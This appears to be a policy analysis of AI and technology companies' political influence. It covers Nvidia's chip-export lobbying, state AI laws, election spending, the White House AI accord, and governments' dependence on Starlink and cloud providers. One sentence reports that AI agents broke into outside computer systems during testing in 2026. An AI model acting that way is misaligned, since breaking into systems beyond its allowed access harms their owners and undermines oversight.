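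In the forum by Atal and colleagues, Alina Utrata reverses the usual meanings of "structural" and "instrumental" power, using "structural" for lobbying and donations and "instrumental" for control over investment. Her argument doesn't depend on these labels, because she argues that technology companies also have another kind of power, over the computer systems that governments rely on.

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal result. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies and cost each customer a few dollars, so only the companies organise. In one test, Stigler found that the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s tended to be higher where farmers owned many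 trucks, and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete. If Stigler is right, a company's support for a rule does not prove that the rule is strict.

Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen described a newer channel in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). People use the largest platforms every day and dislike losing them, so a platform can get its users to lobby for it. When New York City considered capping the number of Uber cars in 2015, Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits it predicted under the mayor's plan. The city dropped the plan, though it passed a cap three years later. Culpepper and Thelen think this power weakens when people respond to a company as citizens rather than as consumers. That may be why AI companies have made little use of this power in the disputes below, where the public was already wary of AI.

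### Nvidia and chip sales to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train advanced AI models, and it wants to sell them in China. It cannot do so freely because of *export controls*, which require a government licence before a product is sent or made available to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

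Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that US export controls on AI chips had backfired. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese rivals the motive and government support to catch up, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He expected the Chinese market to be worth $50 billion in 2026.

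Huang took this argument directly to the president. The two first met in January 2025, and Trump was soon calling Huang at night about major decisions, according to *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published by Hindustan Times. Nvidia promised to invest $500 billion in the United States and committed $25 million to a new White House ballroom. Trump often overruled officials who raised concerns about Huang.

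The rules then changed several times:

- In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.
- In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide.
- In July 2025, days after Huang met Trump, it agreed to license the H20 after all. Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.
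- In January 2026 Huang won Trump's approval to sell China the more powerful H200, as The Tribune's *Scandal-hit Jensen Huang quits as Nvidia CEO* recounts.

Huang's lobbying probably mattered most for the H20, because the government reversed a decision that was only three months old. Negotiations with China also helped him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the H20 licences were part of a bargain over rare earths, which American manufacturers needed. It is harder to credit Nvidia with the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, since foreign governments and other American companies had also protested against it.

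Structural power, the influence a company has without lobbying because others depend on it, also played a part. The American AI industry ran on Nvidia's chips, and Trump said in July 2025 that he had wondered about breaking the company up until he "found out it's not that easy in that business".

Huang persuaded the US government to let Nvidia sell chips in China, but the permission brought in little revenue. In August 2026 Nvidia said that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero and that it expected no change that quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. Sales also depended on the Chinese government, whose regulators had been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips since 2025. That probably explains much of the shortfall.

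#### The November 2026 rule

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence officials suspected, without proof, of gathering information for China. Four days later, BIS released its strictest chip rule since Trump returned to office. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

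The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 chip, a model from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. A leading AI company trains its models on many thousands of chips. The rule therefore blocks large-scale renting, which Chinese companies had used to get around the ban on buying chips.

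BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, had joined Huang in pushing to relax restrictions on chip sales, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026).

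Lutnick sided with the industry, so other parts of the government took over his agency's work. This closely resembles regulatory capture, but his sympathy for exports does not prove that Nvidia controlled him, since he was also carrying out the president's policy. The rule is too long to have been written in four days, so officials had probably begun it before Huang fell. The scandal may therefore have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

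Trump stood by Huang, who was running Nvidia again before the end of November. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes how Republicans and Democrats demanded tighter limits after Huang's return. Congress is considering several bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would give it a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, and the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track where their products end up. The Senate has put provisions from several of the bills into its version of the annual defence bill, according to VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. If Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027, their supporters will have to start again. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Huang was still answering questions on Capitol Hill on December 3.

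In an earlier book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argued that companies do best on technical questions that few voters follow. Chip licensing was such a question for most of 2025 and 2026, and Huang's relationship with the president could change the policy. He would find it much harder to win over 535 members of Congress when voters are paying attention.

### The fight over state AI laws

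Most American AI companies would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws, and many would prefer that the federal law impose few requirements. Federal law can override state law, which is called *pre-emption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it as too blunt.

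The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on July 1, 2025. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and child safety campaigners had objected to it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the night before, and once the ban was clearly going to fail, its supporters also voted to remove it, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz. The vote was still a heavy defeat for some of the richest companies in the world, whose political allies had written the ban into a must-pass bill.

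The companies had more success with the president. Late in 2025 Huang told a small group in the Oval Office that Trump needed to act against a patchwork of state rules, according to Hindustan Times. Trump posted on social media soon afterwards and signed an executive order on December 11. As Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework* explains, the order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. But a president cannot repeal state laws, so developers still had to obey them unless Congress or a court decided otherwise.

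States kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, already enacted, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster noted that month.

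The companies failed to stop these laws but had more influence over their contents. In 2024, California's legislature passed a much tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and could have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. New York's legislature originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but negotiations with the governor cut the maximum to $1 million. Illinois, however, requires audits, so the companies have not been able to limit every state to disclosure rules.

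OpenAI has since changed its approach. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal regulation that would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework, which it calls "reverse federalism". Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint came out the day after a White House executive order on AI, in a week when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders. A company that has to follow the state laws anyway loses little by supporting a federal law that copies them, and may benefit considerably if that law also prevents states from passing stricter ones.

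### Election spending in 2026

AI companies and their executives also tried to influence who writes the laws. American law limits direct donations to candidates, but a *super PAC* may spend any amount on a race if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state-by-state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

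The two sides opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Mukunda calls it a proxy war, with companies or executives from OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic backing different candidates. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the race, while a winning House candidate typically spends about $3 million on a whole campaign. But $29 million was a small sum for the industry. Anthropic took in that much revenue every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

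The winner had co-sponsored the state AI safety bill that much of the industry had fought. Mukunda nevertheless thinks the spending may have worked, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. Fear of being targeted can then influence politicians even if the industry spends nothing more.

This is plausible but very hard to test, because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce. Evidence would be politicians who dropped AI bills after the primary and gave the money as their reason, or who became quieter about AI than colleagues in safe seats. Deterrence should also be weaker when both sides have money, because a legislator who supports safety rules now risks an attack from one super PAC but can hope for help from another.

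The general election in November went badly for the companies that had drawn closest to Trump. Democrats made large gains, and some people at Meta began to ask whether courting the president had done more harm than good, according to the Hindustan Times' article on Powell McCormick. Despite its spending, the AI industry did not get a Congress it was comfortable with. But AI was only one issue among many, so we can infer little from the result about how well the industry's political spending works.

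### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during testing, the administration considered creating an AI regulator. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-run body, supervised by a government agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. An AI version would have examined advanced models before their release. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, proposed a looser, voluntary association like the one that represents Hollywood studios. Elon Musk supported that idea, according to a Politico report summarised by Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper.

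Trump phoned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in the week of August 17. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the FINRA model. Someone else briefed on the call said he asked only for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch views, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*. Zuckerberg also published an essay that month arguing that delaying an AI model's release by even one month would risk America's lead over China.

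Hassabis's proposal would have given the industry more state-like power than Zuckerberg's position would have. A body that can fine companies and keep products off the market exercises part of the state's power over law, and if Congress had set it up, Congress would have delegated that power to it. Zuckerberg wanted less regulation, regardless of who regulated.

#### How the accord came about

The administration set up neither body in the next few weeks. In late September, at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they talked about AI regulation. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the accord to this conversation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang, wrote a draft and sent it to other executives before a White House lunch on September 29. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*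 (Stan, 2026) reported that Politico's sources also described him as the chief architect, and that two of them said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Six companies signed: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The signatories committed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists:

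1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

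#### What it binds companies to

The accord legally binds the companies to almost nothing. It contains no penalties and originally had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company chooses its own auditor and testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the audit reports go to the companies' own boards and not to any public authority. A company that ignored the accord might still face some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated broken public promises about privacy as deception, but the commission would have to choose to bring a case.

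The companies agreed at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet the December deadline, they will have auditors more than a year before Illinois's law requires them, though Illinois can take a company to court for not having one.

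Zuckerberg's role in the accord is the best-documented case of a company writing American AI policy. Whether he changed how strictly the government regulates is less clear. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the people at the labs had to accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. So the administration would probably have settled for self-policing without Zuckerberg. He had much more effect if his call in August stopped officials who were about to create a FINRA-style body, but accounts of the call conflict and do not establish that it did.

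### Do AI companies want the same thing?

AI companies disagree about most of these questions, so it is misleading to talk about "the industry" getting its way. Anthropic has supported export controls on chips, while Nvidia fought them. Hassabis wanted a regulator and Zuckerberg did not. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing sides in the elections. According to Görgen, Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before the lunch at which he signed Zuckerberg's accord, and the day after the dinner he took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. When companies disagree, any decision is bound to please some of them, so finding one that is pleased proves little about company influence.

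Technology companies also often lose fights over AI rules, which suggests that they do not control policy. They lost in the Senate in 2025, in three state capitals, and over the November chip rule.

Even so, companies that disagree in public may agree on how far regulation should go. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, observed that industry would have been in charge under both models the White House considered in August. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes keeping options off the agenda, which leaves no visible defeat to study. A government agency with its own inspectors and the authority to block a model's release does not seem to have been on the White House's list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing their own standards body, which they plan to launch by early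 2027.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August 2026 to discuss the rules for advanced models, and that smaller labs were unhappy that the government kept the resulting rulebook private. Stigler would have expected this, because established companies gain from rules that newcomers cannot see, even when those companies disagree about other things.

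The argument about agendas is weaker than it looks for the White House, because Trump would have left a strong regulator off the list anyway. It also doesn't fit the states, where legislators did consider liability, large fines and compulsory audits. The companies bargained hard over these measures and got liability and fines removed or reduced, but not compulsory audits in Illinois.

### Which outcomes to credit to the companies

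Companies were mostly responsible for the text of the accord, which one chief executive drafted and others signed within days. They were probably also mostly responsible for the H20 reversal in July 2025 and the H200 approval that followed, since many officials were opposed and the president listened to Huang. The trade talks with China make their role in the H20 reversal less certain. Huang seems to have affected when Trump issued the order against state AI laws, but it is doubtful that he caused the order itself, because Sacks and Republicans in Congress had wanted to pre-empt those laws for months.

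New York's weaker penalties and California's move from liability to disclosure probably resulted from lobbying, but governors who want AI companies to stay and grow in their states might have made similar changes without being lobbied. That would be structural power, which leaves less evidence than lobbying does. There is no good evidence yet that election spending has changed a law.

The absence of a strong federal AI law is the outcome that matters most to these companies, and the hardest to attribute to their influence. The companies lobbied against such a law, but Trump also opposes one, and Congress passes few laws of any kind. The new Congress will make it easier to tell how much each of these factors matters, because many of its members are wary of AI and some of the companies now say they want a federal law.

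All of this was influence, the lowest of the three grades of power. Huang needed Trump's approval for every chip he wanted to sell in China, and other officials tightened the rules while Trump was still defending him.

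## Government dependence on company systems

*Infrastructural power* is the ability to affect a government by controlling a system it relies on. A company with this power can change the system or switch it off without persuading anyone, whereas lobbying works only if an official agrees to do something. In the forum by Atal and colleagues, Utrata argues that what is new about technology companies is this power rather than any escape from the state. Her main example is the war in Ukraine, where she writes that Musk did not need to influence Ukrainian officials because he could "press a button".

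### How dependence builds up

A government usually becomes dependent in four steps:

1. It adopts a company's system because the system is better or cheaper than its own.
2. Its own capacity shrinks. It stops paying for the old system, and the people who could have built or run an alternative leave.
3. Switching becomes costly, because its records are in the supplier's formats, other software connects to the system, and thousands of employees know only that product.
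4. The supplier can then refuse a request, alter the service or withdraw it, and the government has to live with the result for as long as switching takes.

The US Army went through the first two steps with software for analysing battlefield intelligence. It spent years developing its own, but in 2016 the data analysis company Palantir sued for a chance to compete. A judge ruled that the Army had not properly considered commercial products before commissioning its own, and Palantir went on to win the work. In *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out that two decades ago the Defense Department would have owned such software and probably written it. Now it pays a subscription, and they say the supplier can turn the product off at the source. That may exaggerate the danger, since software on the military's own networks would probably keep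 running for a while after a dispute, though it would get worse without updates and the company's engineers.

A government's threat to change suppliers is less credible when switching is expensive. Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for a system, a rival offers an equivalent for the same price, and moving would cost $30 million. Over a five-year contract, the current supplier could charge up to $16 million a year before moving would save the ministry money. The switching cost also protects a supplier that refuses a government's request, as Anthropic did in 2026 when the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on military use of its models.

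The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of this for trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s Nazi Germany bought up the exports of its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. By 1938 it took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of German trade. Either country could stop trading, but only Bulgaria would suffer much. Hirschman concluded that the power a country gets from being able to interrupt trade depends on how much the other side gains from that trade and how long and painful the search for a substitute would be. He also noted that people who live off the trade will press their own government to keep the stronger partner happy.

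Hirschman describes power held by a state. So does *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, which explains how global networks give some states power over others. Networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the biggest one. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) or cut others off from it (the *chokepoint effect*). After 2001, the United States obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

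Farrell and Newman treat the company at the hub of a network mainly as an instrument of the state, whereas Utrata thinks the company itself has the power. The disagreement matters a great deal to a government deciding whether the company or the state behind it is the greater threat, and Starlink is the best case for testing the two views.

### Starlink in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov publicly asked Musk for satellite internet. Hindustan Times' *Is US limiting Starlink in Ukraine?* reports that the first 500 terminals arrived two days later and that Ukraine had 15,000 by July. It values SpaceX's contribution in 2022 at $80 million. Hospitals and power companies used the terminals first, but soldiers were soon using them to direct artillery and fly drones.

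*Ілон Маск отримав надзвичайний вплив на війну в Україні через Starlink* (Головне в Україні), a summary of an article in The Atlantic, quotes an estimate of more than 250,000 Starlink terminals in the war zone by October 2026. A senior American officer said that Ukraine's war effort would effectively stop without them. Starlink had more than nine million customers worldwide by the end of 2025, so Ukraine's terminals were equivalent to less than 3% of its customer base. Ukraine therefore depended on Starlink much more than Starlink depended on Ukraine, the kind of imbalance that Albert Hirschman described as a source of power in trade between countries.

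#### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Many accounts of 2022 conflate two incidents. In the first, Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with remote-controlled boats full of explosives. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson withdrew the claim within days. According to the Washington Post's correction, reproduced in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, coverage within 100 km of the coast was already off before the attack. When the Ukrainians found out, they asked Musk to activate it, and he refused.

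Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). The Russian ambassador in Washington had warned him that attacking Crimea could lead to nuclear war. Musk later added that American sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have switched it on if the president had directed him to. President Biden gave no such directive, so it is unknown whether Musk would have complied.

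The second incident is more serious if it happened as reported. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three sources, that Musk had ordered a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage during Ukraine's autumn 2022 counteroffensive in the Kherson region, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. RBC-Ukraine reports that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connections, artillery units struggled to find targets, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson anyway.

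SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. Ukrainian officials confirmed the outages, but these do not prove that Musk gave an order, because SpaceX blocked service in Russian-held areas and troops advancing into them could have lost their connection before anybody updated the map. The claim that Musk gave the order therefore depends on the three unnamed people.

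Utrata writes that Musk disabled Starlink access in 2022 to thwart a Ukrainian counteroffensive. That matches the Kherson report but not the corrected account of Crimea, in which he declined to extend service that Ukraine did not already have there. The difference affects how much power one attributes to him, because any supplier can refuse a new request but very few can stop an army's advance by withdrawing a service it already uses.

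#### The Pentagon's contract

In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Ukraine's Starlink service, then dropped the request after it leaked. The Pentagon had very little leverage over the company at the time. Lockwood, in the same forum as Utrata, quotes a senior official recalling a series of meetings about what to do: "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract". In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. Ukrainian forces also came to use Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX sells to governments and armed forces.

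Other governments also paid, without gaining much control. Poland was spending about $50 million a year on Ukraine's Starlink subscriptions in March 2025, when its foreign minister said it would look for another supplier if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk replied, correctly, that Starlink had no substitute.

Taggart and Schindler write that Musk threatened to restrict Starlink unless Ukraine signed a favourable minerals agreement. But Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had made the threat, and Musk called the report false. If the report was correct, the United States used an American company's system as a bargaining chip, as Farrell and Newman would expect.

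Dependence can also cause unintended harm. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces wrote that it was down along the entire front, and service took about two and a half hours to return, according to Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene*.

Ukraine has benefited from SpaceX's control too. In early 2026 Russia began fitting Starlink terminals to its attack drones. Fedorov, by then defence minister, asked Musk for help. Within a week SpaceX had made every terminal in Ukraine disconnect if it moved faster than 72 km/h, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026). Ukraine's faster drones used Starshield.

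#### The October 2026 restrictions

On October 10, 2026, President Trump, who blamed Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries for high fuel prices before the midterm elections, said that President Zelensky "better damn well stop". Musk wrote that Zelensky had gone too far. The next day, a Ukrainian volunteer group that supplies terminals advised military units to prepare their backup communications.

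On October 14, Starshield terminals began to disconnect at speeds above about 160 km/h. The limit affected fast drones most, including those that intercept Russian attacks. Some units lost drones worth millions of dollars and cancelled missions, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Ukrainian officials said missiles got through their air defences as a result. Service returned on October 24, when Ukraine reported stable connections above 400 km/h.

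Accounts of who imposed the limit conflict:

- *Musk ordered it.* This is what American officials and others told the Wall Street Journal, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk holds a switch over the war in Ukraine*. Some officials said he acted alone, but one person said he had spoken to Trump and other senior officials first.
- *The White House ordered it.* Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters this, as Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, recounts.
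- *SpaceX restricted only the civilian service.* CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* reports Musk's admission on October 24 that the company had throttled Starlink. He said it was closing a loophole that allowed offensive drone strikes, and that the US government controlled Starshield.
- *Nobody ordered it.* Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that it "sort of happened". Trump said that it was not him and that he did not think it was Musk.

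Musk's explanation of the civilian restriction is weak because civilian terminals in Ukraine were already limited to between 70 and 90 km/h. According to The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026), Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said this limit made the terminals physically unusable for medium-range and deep strikes.

Musk seems more likely to have coordinated with the White House in some way than to have acted alone. The limit took effect four days after Trump's public warning, and Trump said he later told Musk to "put it back". CNN reported that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told lawmakers the decision came from the White House. SpaceX had an obvious motive to blame the government, but the defence officials had less reason to. However, CNN had only one source for those conversations, and no document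 has settled the matter.

If the White House gave the order, the US government used Starlink, a company's network, against a country that depends on it. If Musk acted alone, he altered a service the US government had bought, and for ten days the government could not or would not reverse the change. Ukrainian commanders could not tell which had happened, so they did not know whom to negotiate with.

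The investigation has been slow. Nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to look into the Starlink restrictions, and he replied that the Air Force was better placed to answer, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026). On November 12, Zelensky said the speed limits were back. SpaceX told Axios there had been "no change", according to Kyiv Independent's *US Democrats direct Musk to preserve records on Ukraine's Starlink restriction*. Senator Richard Blumenthal has given SpaceX until January 4, 2027, to hand over documents, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026).

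Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee in January, has threatened to restrict funding for systems SpaceX develops. He wrote that his committee could not pay for government systems "that the government will not fully control". But the United States depends on SpaceX for satellites and launches, and Mollman notes that this makes it hard to cut the company's funding without harming the military. Congress has far more authority over SpaceX than Ukraine does, but it still faces a milder form of the same problem.

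### Company or home state?

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions bar American companies from providing him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. European politicians took this as proof that the United States could cut off their own offices' access to American companies' services.

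Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. This can be true even though Khan lost his account, because the court kept its own. Microsoft's statement does not make clear who closed Khan's account. Either way, the reason was American law rather than any quarrel between Microsoft and the prosecutor, so the case fits Farrell and Newman's theory better than Utrata's.

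The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services on its own initiative, although Israel is a close ally of the United States and no American official had publicly asked for this. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out within days of the first report, so the loss was probably small. Utrata notes that activists have campaigned for companies to use their infrastructural power this way on behalf of human rights.

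These cases suggest that a company's home state has the final say when it has made a decision and has a law to enforce it. The company has the most discretion when its government is silent or divided, as it was over Crimea in 2022. A foreign customer is exposed to both the home state's decisions and the company's.

SpaceX's hold over Ukraine does not fit neatly into the three grades of power. It looks independent because Ukraine could not overrule the company. But SpaceX could only stop Ukrainian drones from flying, not direct them, and Ukraine's government went on commanding its army with worse communications. Infrastructural power is mostly a veto, which can decide a battle or extract a concession, but a company would need much more than that to govern.

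Utrata also applies the idea to Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff took over computer systems at several American agencies in early 2025. She cites court documents showing that they could alter the Treasury code that controls payments such as tax refunds. Treasury officials told the court that one staff member had briefly received this access by mistake. DOGE is a poor example of corporate power because Musk was using the president's authority, but it shows how quickly somebody who controls a payment system could stop money that Congress had approved, without changing any law.

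### How much governments depend on company systems

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63% of the world's cloud computing market, according to Logan's essay in the same forum. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that the three have about 70% of the European market, while European companies have about 15%. Amazon said in 2020 that it hosted services for more than 6,000 government agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. Indonesia has moved its whole immigration service to Amazon's cloud, and the Philippine police have moved their licensing services there.

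Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year. It also found that technical barriers and fees for moving data discourage switching, though some customers presumably stay because they are satisfied.

Using an American cloud also exposes a government to the panopticon effect, a state's ability to gather information through companies under its jurisdiction. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

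Palantir's software combines information from many databases so that officials can search it and act on it. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, though it has not committed to spending that much. In England, the National Health Service is paying Palantir and its partners up to £330 million over seven years for a platform that connects hospitals' data.

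That comes to about £47 million a year, a tiny share of English health spending. Poland paid a similar amount towards Ukraine's Starlink subscriptions. Neither sum measures the harm a sudden shutdown would do, so budgets are a poor guide to dependence. A better measure would be how long a hospital or a brigade could work normally without the system, but few governments publish such information.

#### National AI projects

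AI companies now sell governments "sovereign AI" as a way out of this dependence. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to produce AI using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. By 2025, it was working on such projects with more than ten countries, including India, Japan and Denmark. In August 2025, it said it expected more than $20 billion in revenue from these projects that financial year. OpenAI began its "OpenAI for Countries" programme in 2025 and announced data centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

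Governments have good reasons to want AI of their own. The United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026). Only 32 countries have AI data centres. A model's output can also matter to a state. South Korea's interest in national language models grew after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed territory.

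A country that buys its own chips gains some control over its computing. The machines are on its soil, its police can guard the building, and no foreign cloud company can close its account. But it still needs the supplier's software and, a few years later, new chips. The sale may also require a US export licence, which can carry conditions. Song and colleagues explain that the United Arab Emirates got access to American computing by accepting export controls and limits on collaboration with China.

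### The comparison with oil

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare these sales with the agreements that Western oil companies made in the Middle East in the twentieth century. They see several similarities:

- *The language of partnership.* Standard Oil of California's Saudi venture took the name Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), called its work a partnership and presented itself as helping the king to build a modern nation. Nvidia's publicity uses similar language about national leadership in AI.
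- *Local names on foreign companies.* British companies held 43.75% of the Iraq Petroleum Company's profits between them. American cloud companies now sell "European" clouds.
- *Technical terms that hide who is in control.* The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company calculated Iran's royalties with complicated formulas, which kept negotiations on the formula and away from who should own the oil.
- *Training that creates operators.* Oil companies taught local workers to use particular machines, while research and engineering stayed elsewhere. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, where many use its models and tools.

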